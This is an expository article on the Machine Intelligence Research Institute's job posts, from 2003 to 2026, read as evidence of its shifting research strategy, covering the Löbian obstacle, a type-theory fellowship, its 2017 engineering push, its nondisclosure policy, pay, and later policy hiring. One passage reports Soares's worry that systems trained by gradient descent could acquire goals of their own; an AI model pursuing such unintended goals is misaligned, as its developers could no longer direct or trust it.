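# MIRI's hiring posts and what they reveal about its research strategy

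## MIRI, its changes of strategy, and job posts as evidence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI more intelligent than people. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) gives its mission as ensuring that such AI has a positive impact on the world. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), and it took its present name in January 2013. Most of its research has concerned AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

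MIRI has always explained its work publicly. Its blog, whose oldest surviving post dates from July 2007, publishes research announcements, fundraising appeals, and strategy updates in which its leaders state their priorities and explain why they changed them. It has also included newsletters since July 2012. Older material is on mailing lists and on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI that Yudkowsky started in 2009. Notices seeking staff, interns or fellows appear in all these places, often in the last paragraph of a post about something else, so "job post" has to include these notices as well as the formal advertisements on a careers page.

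### Phases of strategy

MIRI's main line of work has changed several times:

- 2000 to about 2003. The founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality with it.
- From about 2003. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment, which it then called the problem of "Friendly AI".
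- About 2006 to 2012. MIRI put its main effort into building communities concerned with threats to human survival and with better reasoning in general.
- From 2013. The focus moved to agent foundations, mathematical research on how an agent should reason and decide when it is part of the world it reasons about. MIRI also tried to give the young alignment field outside its walls a good start.
- 2017 to 2020. MIRI pursued a new, programming-heavy and largely unpublished set of alignment projects (the 2017 research directions), which its leaders scaled back in 2020 after losing hope in them.
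- 2021 and 2022. Its leaders looked for a better plan, kept the older research going on a smaller scale, and debated their views with other researchers.
- Since 2023. Policy and communications come first and research second, with the aim of an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, a change that followed a rise in public and official concern.

The boundaries between the phases are less sharp than the dates suggest, especially the first. Yudkowsky stopped rushing around 2003, but MIRI still aimed to build an AI itself. It was recruiting for that purpose in 2004 and still planning a development team in 2012. Its official statement of purpose for 2013, which Timelines reproduces from tax filings, kept open the option to "implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals" if necessary.

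### Notices of the Singularity Institute years

MIRI's founding plan was to build software. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) described a route to smarter-than-human intelligence through a "seed AI", a program that improves itself until it can decide what to do next. The earliest call for staff that Timelines lists is an update Yudkowsky sent to a mailing list on April 30, 2003. MIRI needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and Yudkowsky hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book on rationality. That book presumably became the long series of essays from which LessWrong grew. If so, the community-building phase began partly as a way to recruit.

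A year later, Tyler Emerson, MIRI's new executive director, published a fuller notice in the first issue of its bulletin, *The SIAI Voice* (Emerson, 2004). MIRI was looking for people with "software engineering and cognitive science expertise" to join a team that would build the world's first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The team had two confirmed members, one of them Yudkowsky. It would not start work on the program until MIRI had a complete theory of how to make it Friendly. Much of that theory was still missing, but Emerson thought MIRI was close enough to starting that it could begin gathering developers. The notice mentioned no salary, but said that volunteers who qualified might start at once, part-time or full-time.

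In the same bulletin, Emerson sought donors to match $10,000 in gifts, all for what the bulletin called a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky. The donations listed for March and April came to less than $10,000. Money had been short for some time. When the Atkinses could no longer pay for Yudkowsky's research fellowship, *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* (Yudkowsky, 2002) put the cost at $24,000 a year plus free housing and asked readers for leads on small foundations or individual donors who might take it over. The organisation was struggling to fund one researcher, so it could not afford to hire the core team it wanted for such an ambitious software project.

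By 2009 the notices had a different tone. In the spring, *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* invited people to spend the summer in the San Francisco Bay Area. Applicants needed only one of the traits it listed, which included "dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy", a record of academic papers, marketing skill, and the ability to get dull jobs done reliably. Software skill was still on the list, but now specifically for projects other than AI, such as web tools for forecasting. Fifteen LessWrong readers came to a house in Santa Clara that summer, and in December Anna Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (2009) opened the programme to applicants all year round. Salamon added legal background, extraversion and management experience to the wish list, and offered room, board and airfare but no stipend. She also urged people who doubted that they were good enough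 to apply anyway, because an extra application took little time to read and missing a capable person would be a big loss.

These calls fit the community-building phase well. MIRI wanted people who cared about the risk and had talent in mathematics or many other areas. It would work out their roles later.

### An agent that must trust its successor

Mathematical ability became the main talent MIRI looked for in 2012 and 2013 because of the problems it was researching. A good example is the Löbian obstacle, which the visiting researcher Qiaochu Yuan presented to about 50 supporters at a party in San Francisco on April 11, 2013, when MIRI relaunched itself as a mathematics institute.

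Suppose that a program runs a chemical plant. It takes an action only after proving that the action is safe, and it proves things in a fixed formal system, T, made up of axioms and rules of inference. The program now considers handing over to a successor that runs faster but follows the same rule and uses the same system T. This ought to be the easiest case of trust there is. The program cannot check the successor's future actions one by one, though, since a program that could foresee them all would have little use for a successor. It has to "globally affirm the correctness" of the successor's judgements, as Nik Weaver put it in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). The natural argument runs as follows:

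1. The successor opens a valve only if T proves that opening that valve is safe. (The program can read this off the successor's code.)
2. If T proves that opening a valve is safe, then opening it is safe.
3. So any valve that the successor opens is safe to open.

The program accepts only what T can prove, and T cannot prove step 2, however obvious it looks. Write □p for "T proves p". Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if T proves □p → p, then T proves p. So T can prove step 2 for a particular valve only if it can already prove that the valve is safe. If T could prove step 2 for every valve, it would prove every valve safe, including the one that floods the building with chlorine. Andrew Critch similarly notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that a system able to prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable,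 it is true" could prove the hypothesis even if it were false.

The proof of the theorem is short. Any system strong enough for arithmetic can express a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then p". Suppose that T proves □p → p, and reason inside T. If T proves ψ, then T proves "if T proves ψ, then p". T can also verify that it has proved ψ, so T proves p, and by the assumption p is true. This establishes "if T proves ψ, then p", which is equivalent to ψ. T has therefore proved ψ and can verify that it has, so p follows. The problem is widespread because the argument requires so little. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that the standard logics of knowledge and belief in game theory, computer science and philosophy become inconsistent in the same way once an agent can reason about itself.

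One way around the problem is to give the successor a weaker system that T can prove sound, but each generation then reasons with less than the one before, which is a poor basis for self-improvement. Weaver suggested letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its own code it may rewrite. In November 2012, the four participants in MIRI's first research workshop tried using probabilities instead of proofs. The idea came from Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and the group spent most of the week showing that one version after another would fail before finding one that might work. Progress since then has been partial. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not constrain agents who reason probabilistically, and they sketch conditions under which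 such agents would not want to modify themselves. One of their results rests on what they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption".

Mathematics departments select for the research-level logic this kind of work requires, but for little else it requires, and the other requirements are harder to meet. Because no textbook states the problem, a mathematician has to start from a vague worry, such as whether a machine's successors will keep its goals, and find the formal question that captures it. The mathematician then has to tolerate weeks of impossibility results, with no system to run experiments on and few colleagues outside one small nonprofit who consider the question urgent.

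### The search for mathematicians, 2012–2013

In *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, posted in June 2012, Luke Muehlhauser, executive director from 2011 to 2015, described the researchers MIRI needed. These "superhero mathematicians" would have ability at about the level of a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and would also be trustworthy, altruistic, determined, unusually rational and committed to reducing AI risk. Trustworthiness mattered because much of the work might be dangerous if others obtained it, and commitment because a hedge fund or Google might otherwise hire away someone with dangerous knowledge. Muehlhauser conceded that the number of such people might be close to zero, so MIRI would have to train its own. It would find people with mathematical ability, which seemed the hardest trait to teach, train them in rationality and AI risk, keep the few who became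 committed, and try out the best for three months. *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, from the same series of posts, listed ways to find candidates, including sponsoring mathematics and programming contests and publishing a list of open problems attractive enough to interest people who did not care about AI risk.

Readers on LessWrong criticized the plan. One asked who would catch the mistakes of the team's only philosopher if everyone else was a mathematician. Another estimated that Olympiad medals would yield fewer than 500 candidates a year, and said that winning a medal did not make someone altruistic. Muehlhauser replied that he had meant a level of ability, not the medal itself. A gold medallist said that no one had called with a job offer in twenty years, which suggests that MIRI would have had little competition for some of these people.

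The change of strategy became official in April 2013, when MIRI (2013) announced on its blog that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on mathematics. It said that good strategic and philosophical research was hard to buy because few people could do it, whereas a clearly stated mathematical problem could interest any mathematician with the right background, whether or not they worried about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on a draft of MIRI's first result within hours of its posting. This reasoning is a little inconsistent with the specification of the year before, because if clearly stated problems attract ordinary mathematicians, superheroes are needed mainly to state the problems clearly.

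The post ended with an appeal for "smart, productive mathematicians", but MIRI wrote that it might or might not hire researchers that year. Money was one constraint, but the larger reason was that small workshops, at about $5,000 each, were a cheaper way than hiring to learn how to produce this research. Yudkowsky gave much the same account that October in a meeting recorded by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, in *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). He described workshops as a tactic within a broader strategy of gathering people who could map the theoretical problems and finding the money to fund them.

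### Job posts as evidence

A job post is good evidence of the skills an organisation wanted when it was posted. MIRI's notices alone show the move from AI developers (2004) to capable generalists (2009) to mathematicians (2013). Many also give pay and location, though the notices with the most exact terms can be the least informative about strategy. *The Singularity Institute is hiring remote HTML & WordPress workers* offered $12 an hour for at least 20 hours a week from home, to move conference transcripts to a new website. Emerson's 2004 notice set out the whole strategy but named no wage.

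The reasons given in a post need more caution, because a post is also an advertisement. In a bulletin that asked for donations, Emerson judged that it was time to form a development team, although much of the theory of Friendliness was still missing. Eight years later, MIRI was still only planning such a team. MIRI's reasons in 2013 deserve more weight, because they included the unflattering admission that it was short of money and because Yudkowsky repeated the core of them to a sceptical outsider. Undated posts are also hard to match to a strategy. MIRI's *Get Involved With Our Research*, which seeks theorists in computer science, logic and mathematics as well as communications and operations staff, is undated. It links to "Embedded Agency", a series from autumn 2018, so it cannot be older than that, but it could reflect any of several strategies since.

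Job posts also leave out private offers and departures. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, Muehlhauser told supporters in April 2013 that MIRI's full-time executive assistant was leaving because an institute devoted to technical research no longer needed one. That decision was as closely tied to strategy as any vacancy. Posts also don't show whether the plan behind them was sound, which Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell doubted. In a February 2011 conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2011), MIRI's staff heard the objection that few of the impressive people around the institute explicitly endorsed its mission and its ability to carry it out. Karnofsky made his criticisms public in May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, agreed that the complaints about past organisational competence were generally correct.

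Readers can learn whether anyone came only by comparing the texts with results such as applications, attendance, announcements of new staff, and accounts. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, its workshops received 227 serious applications between June and December 2013. By the end of the year, MIRI had judged 60 of the applicants promising and still had 47 applications to process. Of the 60, 23 had attended a workshop. MIRI had previously had little or no contact with about half of those 23, so the open call did reach people outside its existing circle.

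Nate Soares, then at Google, attended the December 2013 workshop and that month published *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a guide to MIRI's paper on the Löbian obstacle. In March 2014, eleven months after the post in which MIRI said it might not hire anyone, MIRI announced new staff, including Soares. He became its executive director in June 2015.

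## What MIRI asked of researchers and engineers, 2014–2018

### Mathematicians by way of workshops

Like Soares, Benya Fallenstein, the other mathematical researcher hired in March 2014, had come through MIRI's workshops, attending four according to MIRI (2014). This was the official route. A month earlier, MIRI had announced in a short notice, *Careers at MIRI*, that it was seeking mathematicians, "as always", to make progress on Friendly AI theory, and had told them to apply to attend a workshop rather than apply for the position directly. The notice gave no salary or list of qualifications. MIRI wanted an ability that no degree certifies, so it made sense to watch candidates work before discussing a job.

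MIRI also had openings for a grants manager, a science writer and an executive assistant. The last opening makes it harder to infer strategy from staffing, because MIRI had decided only ten months earlier that it no longer needed an executive assistant. Either the need returned quickly or strategy was not the only reason for that decision. By April the grants manager job was no longer listed, and Muehlhauser (2014), in *MIRI's April 2014 Newsletter*, described the pay for the three remaining jobs as "competitive" and said that visas were possible.

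### A language implemented within itself

In March 2016 MIRI advertised for a much rarer specialist. *Seeking Research Fellows in Type Theory and Machine Self-Reference* offered a full-time fellowship for a single project, which was to begin with "implementing a strongly typed language within that very language".

A type is a label that identifies a piece of a program to the compiler as, for example, a number or a list of numbers. In languages with dependent types, the label can be as specific as a mathematical statement, such as "a function that takes any list of numbers and returns the same numbers in ascending order". A program can have that type only if it sorts lists, so a program that passes the type check is also a proof that sorting works. MIRI hoped applicants would know languages of this kind, and gave Agda, Coq and Lean as examples. Mathematicians use all three as theorem provers.

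Now suppose that one prover has to reason about another of the same kind, like the program that hands its chemical plant to a successor. It needs some way to treat the other prover's proofs as objects that it can examine. In outline, a researcher could provide one as follows:

1. Define, inside the language, a data type whose members are descriptions of the language's own types.
2. For each described type, define a second data type whose members are descriptions of the programs that have it. Since programs are proofs, these are descriptions of proofs too.
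3. Write functions that inspect and transform the descriptions, and prove in the same language that these functions behave properly.

The first two steps are already difficult. With dependent types, a type can mention programs and a program can mention types, so neither definition can come first. Löb's theorem also limits how far the project can go, because a function that turned every description of a proof into the proof itself would let a sufficiently rich language prove anything. MIRI acknowledged "Gödelian reasons" to think that full self-reference was impossible, but pointed out that many tasks with no general solution have good partial ones, and that people often manage to trust their own reasoning. It judged that existing attempts fell short, since one used a logic that was too weak and another did not let the language represent itself.

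MIRI had some experience with this work. In *Types in High School* (2015), Jack Gallagher describes working on "reflecting type theory" as a MIRI intern the summer after high school, after discussing the idea with someone at a summer school on programming languages. The 2016 fellow would work mostly alone, probably for several years, on a problem that MIRI said might be easier than it looked or substantially harder.

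The post soon no longer matched MIRI's strategy. That August, MIRI (2016) announced that about half of its research would go to a new agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", which assumed that highly capable AI would resemble the machine learning systems of the time. MIRI also gave lower priority to Vingean reflection, its name for the question of how an agent can trust another agent whose reasoning it cannot fully follow. The type theory project was almost certainly part of that area, since MIRI's job post compared it to an effort to model another proof assistant within itself, which came under Vingean reflection. MIRI had seen no major theoretical breakthrough in the area since late 2012. Yet in the same update, MIRI reminded readers that the type theorist job was open.

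MIRI had predicted "limited" progress in this area for 2016 but later rated the result four out of five. Most of the advance came from methods based on probability, where MIRI's researchers had previously used provability, so a type theorist hired in 2017 would have joined the less productive approach.

### Programmers and a reader of papers

The first call for software engineers in this period came in April 2017, together with a change in strategy. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* reported that senior staff now expected AGI sooner than they had a year or two before. They cited growing money and excitement in AI research, the number of leading groups that named AGI as their goal, and clearer signs of profit. They also cited AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, which had overtaken the best professionals without any large conceptual advance. The shift was moderate, and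 MIRI's pooled estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability to no AGI by 2035.

MIRI reasoned that if AGI was closer, it was more likely to share features with existing machine learning, and research had to pay off sooner. It therefore planned to spend the year on new directions it called "very preliminary and exploratory". It would keep them private until at least late 2017, partly because the work might overlap with research on making AI more capable. Publishing it could then bring AGI forward and leave less time for alignment. Privacy would also spare researchers from weighing the safety of each new result. Engineers would build and test ideas "related to machine learning".

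MIRI's *Software Engineer Internship / Staff Openings* (2017) describes internships of two or three months in which engineers would replicate recent machine learning papers, try variations, and learn the field's tools. They would prototype alignment ideas only after succeeding at these tasks. Applicants needed broad and deep programming skill and close familiarity with the basic ideas of alignment, but not experience in machine learning. MIRI planned to try out many more people than it would keep, so the replications, the most conventional machine learning work in any of these posts, were at least partly a way to test candidates.

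By December MIRI was less interested in interns. It added a note to the page saying that it now mainly wanted highly skilled engineers who could work full-time, and MIRI (2017) said in its year-end appeal that it was particularly interested in those with machine learning experience. MIRI expected these engineers to be easier to find than the "pure researchers who can work with a high degree of independence" it had relied on before and still wanted.

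That month MIRI also advertised a new kind of job in *ML Living Library Opening*, which sought "a very specialized autodidact" to read every interesting-looking paper on AI and machine learning and tell everyone else what mattered. The librarian would track trends, answer questions, and help engineers find out why their code was failing. Candidates needed to know the mathematics, program, and explain ideas clearly, since MIRI thought that someone who merely recited symbols would be little better than a web scraper. It would consider people who needed three months of training. MIRI would pay the librarian to become an expert, and in return it hoped for a commitment of several years, in person in the Bay Area.

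### The case for engineers in 2018

MIRI made its fullest hiring argument in November 2018 in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (Soares 2018), a long post written jointly by several MIRI staff and published under Nate Soares's name. It centred on "deconfusion", which Soares defined as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. At ten, he was puzzled that eight plus infinity could still be infinity. Soares thought the best mathematicians of 1700 were puzzled by this too, but by twenty he no longer was, because later mathematicians had worked out coherent concepts that he could learn. He believed that researchers were still similarly confused when they talked about "optimization" or about "aiming" an AI at a goal.

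Agent foundations already had this purpose. In the 2017 research directions, MIRI pursued it by building software on which researchers could test their intuitions. Soares wrote that MIRI had previously only known how to speed up its research with "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician", but could now turn the hours of excellent engineers from many backgrounds into research progress. The work also made it clearer where to go next, so new staff no longer had to share the leaders' research taste so exactly. Engineers would get definite feedback, such as whether their code passed its type check. Soares added that MIRI had more money than before and believed it was short of time.

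Soares set the standard at "high-end Google programmer levels of capability". Applicants did not need a PhD, a background in machine learning, research experience, or "a 1-in-a-million test score or a halo of destiny". This was much less demanding than in 2012, when MIRI wanted superhero mathematicians, but Soares still asked for people who "natively think in math or code" and cared about solving the problem quickly.

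The argument is weakest in assuming that more hours of work would produce more progress, which nobody outside MIRI could check. Soares admitted that the evidence of deconfusion was mostly abstract argument, with only weak support from working demonstrations. MIRI had good reason to believe that it had enough work for more engineers, but it was harder to know whether that work would make anyone less confused.

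### Did MIRI move from mathematics to machine learning?

One of the main themes of MIRI's 2018 update was the search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" as an alternative to gradient descent, the method behind modern machine learning. Gradient descent adjusts a system's internal numbers a little at a time, in whichever direction reduces its errors. Soares worried that a system trained this way could end up with goals of its own. He cited evolution as a precedent, since it selected people for spreading their genes and produced people who use birth control. The update does not suggest that MIRI gave up mathematics for machine learning, although someone who read only the job titles would probably conclude that it had, and the 2016 agenda, the replications, the preference for machine learning experience and the living library all point that way.

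MIRI's tools were also unusual for a machine learning group. It wrote much of its code in Haskell, a language in which programmers build software from mathematical functions with strict types, and its researchers often thought about the code in terms of type theory. Soares said they were "not particularly focused on deep neural networks". A week after the update, MIRI (2018) announced that it had hired Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell developer, and used the announcement to recruit other functional programmers, whose skills it considered especially suitable. Kmett is an imperfect example, because MIRI also said that his own research was separate from its new directions.

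MIRI may have wanted a living library, one person paid to follow machine learning for the team, because it did not expect everyone to follow the field themselves. MIRI did not give this reason, but it fits with the advice eleven months later that engineers needed no background in machine learning. The larger change was from proving theorems on paper to writing programs, though much of the mathematics remained. In a November 2019 question-and-answer session, *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris described the private research as thinking about various kinds of mathematics and implementing things related to it.

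This work may trace back to the 2016 search for a type theorist, but this is an inference. Both called for functional programming and type theory. Soares wrote that Fallenstein had begun the "predecessor" of the new work about three years earlier, around 2015, when Fallenstein was also working on the project to model a proof assistant within itself. While pursuing the new directions, Soares came across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which includes the Löbian obstacle. However, Soares did not say what the predecessor was, and MIRI never described the 2016 project as an early part of the later programme.

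The turn away from gradient descent is also in tension with the reasons MIRI gave in 2017. If AGI was coming sooner and would probably resemble existing systems, a new foundation for optimization would have less time to mature and less chance of adoption. Soares answered that such systems would be too opaque to align in practice, however much researchers improved their robustness, so a new foundation was necessary. Charlie Steiner, a commenter on LessWrong, doubted that it would produce anything better. Steiner argued that any model that can recognise pictures of cats has to be complicated, whatever method produced it, although a different structure might divide the complexity into pieces that people could follow.

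### Research that applicants could not read

The private phase planned for 2017 became a general rule. Under the policy that Soares called "nondisclosed-by-default", MIRI would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

Soares defended the policy partly because explaining half-formed ideas would slow the research, and he thought few outsiders would benefit. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electromagnetism but needed hundreds of pages to convey it. James Clerk Maxwell later put it into a few equations, and physicists could reasonably wait for those.

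The other main reason was danger, which Soares explained with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, makes results more trustworthy but doesn't speed anything up, so its inventor can safely publish. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats from other pictures by itself, but it was central to the discovery of the machine learning methods that can. Soares could not tell which a theory of alignable optimization would resemble. He conceded that the worry mattered less if AGI was close, because new concepts would then have little time to influence how companies built it.

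The uncertainty also affected how people thought. Several researchers, including Soares, noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet examined. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. This was the only reason for which MIRI had something like a test, though the evidence came from the reports of people who knew whether they were in a closed setting and may have liked the idea.

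Soares also listed the drawbacks, starting with recruitment. MIRI would "have a harder time attracting and evaluating new researchers", because sharing less meant fewer chances to try out collaborations. It would also get less outside feedback, find it harder to show donors what they were funding, and be less useful to other alignment researchers. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial and said that MIRI would work to offset the harm to recruitment, mainly through recruiting events. Applicants could use the published mathematics as a sample of the work. Anyone not excited by logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, would probably not enjoy the secret work either.

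Readers raised some of the same problems on LessWrong, where Bensinger (2018) shared the post as *On MIRI's new research directions*. Donald Hobson pointed out that the analysis left out trainees. A bright student who might join MIRI in five years would now have less of its research to read in preparation. A commenter who planned a dissertation in the same area expected to end up duplicating MIRI's insights, but still thought the policy might be beneficial. David Manheim recognised the mental walls from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing threats in public in case they give someone ideas. Hobson's objection seems the most serious for hiring, because recruiting events can reach people who are ready to be interviewed but do less for those still deciding what to study. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) also noted that a larger share of that year's research was private than Scott Garrabrant,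 who led its work on agent foundations, had expected.

### Pay

MIRI's language about money changed more abruptly than its language about skills:

| Date | Whom the terms were for | What MIRI said about pay |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | Mathematician, science writer, executive assistant | "Competitive" |
| March 2016 | Type theorist | Negotiable, with health and dental benefits and up to $3,500 for moving |
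| April 2017 | Engineering interns, with possible staff jobs later | "Below-market rate" |
| December 2017 | Excellent applicants to the research team | "Whatever salary they would need" |
| November 2018 | Engineers and other researchers | "More flexible than people usually suppose" |
| November 2018 | Leading engineers such as Kmett | "Highly competitive salaries" |

In spring 2017 MIRI listed willingness to accept low pay among the qualities of its ideal candidate, explaining that a nonprofit could not compete with the big Bay Area companies. Eight months later it reassured people who assumed that, as a nonprofit, it could not afford them. Part of the difference is the audience, since an intern hoping to learn machine learning will accept less than an established engineer. But MIRI also had more to spend. By the time of its December appeal it had raised about $3.16 million that year, including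 one donation of $1.01 million and $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy, compared with $2.29 million in all of 2016.

"Need" is not the same as market value, and MIRI did not promise to match Google's pay. But its accounts of 2018 show that it acted on the new attitude. It raised the salaries of some existing staff, whom it had been paying "well below market rates". It also spent about $170,000 beyond its original budget on internships for nine people, who stayed about two and a half months each. That is roughly $7,500 per intern per month, if all of it went on wages. MIRI said it would otherwise have struggled to attract many of them, especially the engineers, given their other opportunities. Jaan Tallinn, a long-time donor, provided the initial funding for Kmett.

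### When the openings closed

MIRI later added notes to these pages that give a rough date for the end of each search. The internship post lasted about eight months before MIRI shifted its emphasis to full-time engineers. The living library position stayed open for three years, until MIRI closed it in January 2021, a few weeks after *MIRI 2020 updates and strategy* (2020) included Soares's judgment that the 2017 research directions had "largely failed". MIRI gave no reason, but the timing suggests that the position ended along with the programme it was meant to support.

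The type theorist post is much harder to date. MIRI added a note in 2022 that it was "not actively seeking to fill this role", six years after advertising it and almost as long after lowering the priority of the research behind it. MIRI may have stopped searching years earlier and forgotten to take down the page.

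## What MIRI asked of communications and governance staff since 2023

### Policy ahead of research

After its leaders lost hope in the 2017 research directions, MIRI spent two years looking for a better plan and did little to recruit. It did not try to enlarge its agent foundations team, and often sent researchers and engineers who did not fit its unusual niches to Redwood Research, another alignment nonprofit. It started growing again in 2023, but for different work. MIRI explained the change in January 2024 in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, written by its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon.

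MIRI now thought it very unlikely that alignment research would succeed in time to prevent human extinction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and suggested that catastrophic AGI might need few or no further advances in algorithms. In a poll of most MIRI researchers that autumn, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away.

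Meanwhile the public had become more open to the subject. In March 2023 Yudkowsky argued in TIME for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and his article was the most visited page on the magazine's site for a week. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent machine learning researchers, spoke publicly about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum on AI that Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking those present for their probability of doomsday.

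MIRI therefore ranked policy and communications above research. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, or at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt it later. Communications would serve that aim. New staff would be working on a plan that MIRI's leaders expected to fail. Bourgon said such efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work.

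One reader replied that MIRI was too pessimistic about research. The reader estimated that only ten to twenty people had tried original approaches to alignment, and many of them shared the same assumptions, so their lack of success was weak evidence that the problem was too hard. Physicists had similarly searched for the ether for decades before Einstein dropped the idea of absolute rest. This is a good argument against despair but a weak one against a halt, since more time would also help research that might suddenly succeed. It is a stronger argument against MIRI's choice of staff, because a small organisation that hires writers has less money for people with new approaches to alignment.

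### Managers first

MIRI had filled two senior jobs before it published these reasons. In October 2023, it wrote in *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team* that technical research was no longer its top priority, and introduced Lisa Thiergart as research manager and Gretta Duleba as communications manager. Thiergart was a computer scientist who had worked in machine learning labs and startups and had spent eight months on alignment research. Duleba had led large engineering teams at Google before becoming a relationship counsellor. Judging by the short biographies MIRI published, neither had a background in journalism, public relations or government.

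Howe recalled in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that the communications team began 2024 with only two members, Duleba and Rob Bensinger, and that Bensinger had largely done this work alone since 2014. In hiring rounds early that year, MIRI added two writers and a generalist, Harlan Stewart. In April Stewart revived MIRI's newsletter, which had not appeared since July 2022, and announced that the team expected to grow significantly. MIRI was also accepting applications from researchers and technical writers for a new team on technical governance, which studies the technical side of regulating AI. The team had two members, Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and MIRI wanted five to eight by the end of the year.

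Although policy was the goal, MIRI advertised for communicators and researchers before it advertised for anyone to work mainly with governments, probably partly because US tax law limits lobbying by 501(c)(3) charities like MIRI. It could explain the danger to the public without running into that limit. Bourgon wrote that MIRI worked closely with organisations that were freer to engage in advocacy.

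### Blunt writers

Duleba wrote the communications strategy that MIRI published in May 2024 (MIRI, 2024). Its stated aim was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems) worldwide. She did not expect ordinary politics to achieve this, because legislators tend to weaken strong measures through compromise. She thought they would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned frontier AI would kill everyone, including their own children.

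Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic. MIRI decided against it because many groups already took that approach, audiences knew when someone was manipulating them, and mild language would not move anyone to drastic action. This decision affected whom MIRI could hire. An experienced lobbyist, for example, would presumably have had to give up some usual lobbying practices. MIRI wanted people who communicated extremely well, used only valid arguments, and shared its outlook. Duleba insisted on all three qualities for the first few hires, although candidates with only one or two were much easier to find.

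Once the team was larger, Duleba hoped to hire good writers and teach them MIRI's view of the problem. She thought it was easier to explain AI risk to a competent writer than to teach great writing to someone who already agreed with MIRI. Muehlhauser had reasoned in much the same way in 2012, when MIRI thought it most needed mathematical skill and he proposed to find gifted mathematicians and teach them about AI risk.

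Duleba said staffing was the main thing holding the strategy back. She had work for more writers, a generalist to run projects, a specialist in social media and multimedia, and possibly a managing editor. MIRI also wanted a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, who already had too little time and energy to meet the demand. In the recap of 2024, Howe still described that role as especially hard to fill.

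Duleba distinguished "rock" content, such as books and websites that stay useful for years, from "wave" content, such as interviews and social media posts that follow the news. Someone might hear about MIRI in an interview, read its book to learn more, and then follow it on social media. MIRI could not do everything at once, so it started with rock content, and its first writers had a website, a popular book and a long online reference to work on.

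### Research for a halt

Thiergart had publicly disagreed with the ranking of priorities in the January 2024 update. In a footnote, she accepted that communications and policy work could help in the short term, but thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the longer term. She wanted more staff for empirical work, and she wanted technical research that could support regulation, for example by improving safety standards. She hoped to persuade government science advisers and decision makers at AI companies with technical evidence, which she thought was more promising than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

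The new governance team's first tasks were close to what Thiergart had asked for. Its members would study the limits of responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise stronger precautions as their models become more capable, and look for better standards. They would also respond to requests for comment from the US standards agency NIST, the EU and the UN, and advise policymakers. The April 2024 notice fits Thiergart's dissent at least as well as it fits MIRI's decision to put policy first.

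At the end of 2024, MIRI wanted to add a few more governance researchers and communications specialists in 2025. In September 2025 it posted *Technical Governance Researcher* (2025) to hire researchers and *Manager (Technical Governance Team)* to hire someone to lead them. The researchers would write about AI governance, policy and safety, and work with collaborators and policymakers. When MIRI reposted *Technical Governance Researcher* in June 2026, a job board listed the pay as $120,000 to $200,000 and the location as Berkeley.

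MIRI mainly wanted researchers, but was also interested in a manager, who would handle internal and external relationships and could also do research. Candidates did not have to take on all of these duties. The skills MIRI wanted included a strong background in AI safety, experience with AI policy, and technical knowledge of AI hardware. Hardware, which had mattered little when MIRI's researchers worked on paper or in Haskell, matters a great deal for enforcing a halt because inspectors can count and monitor chips far more easily than ideas or code.

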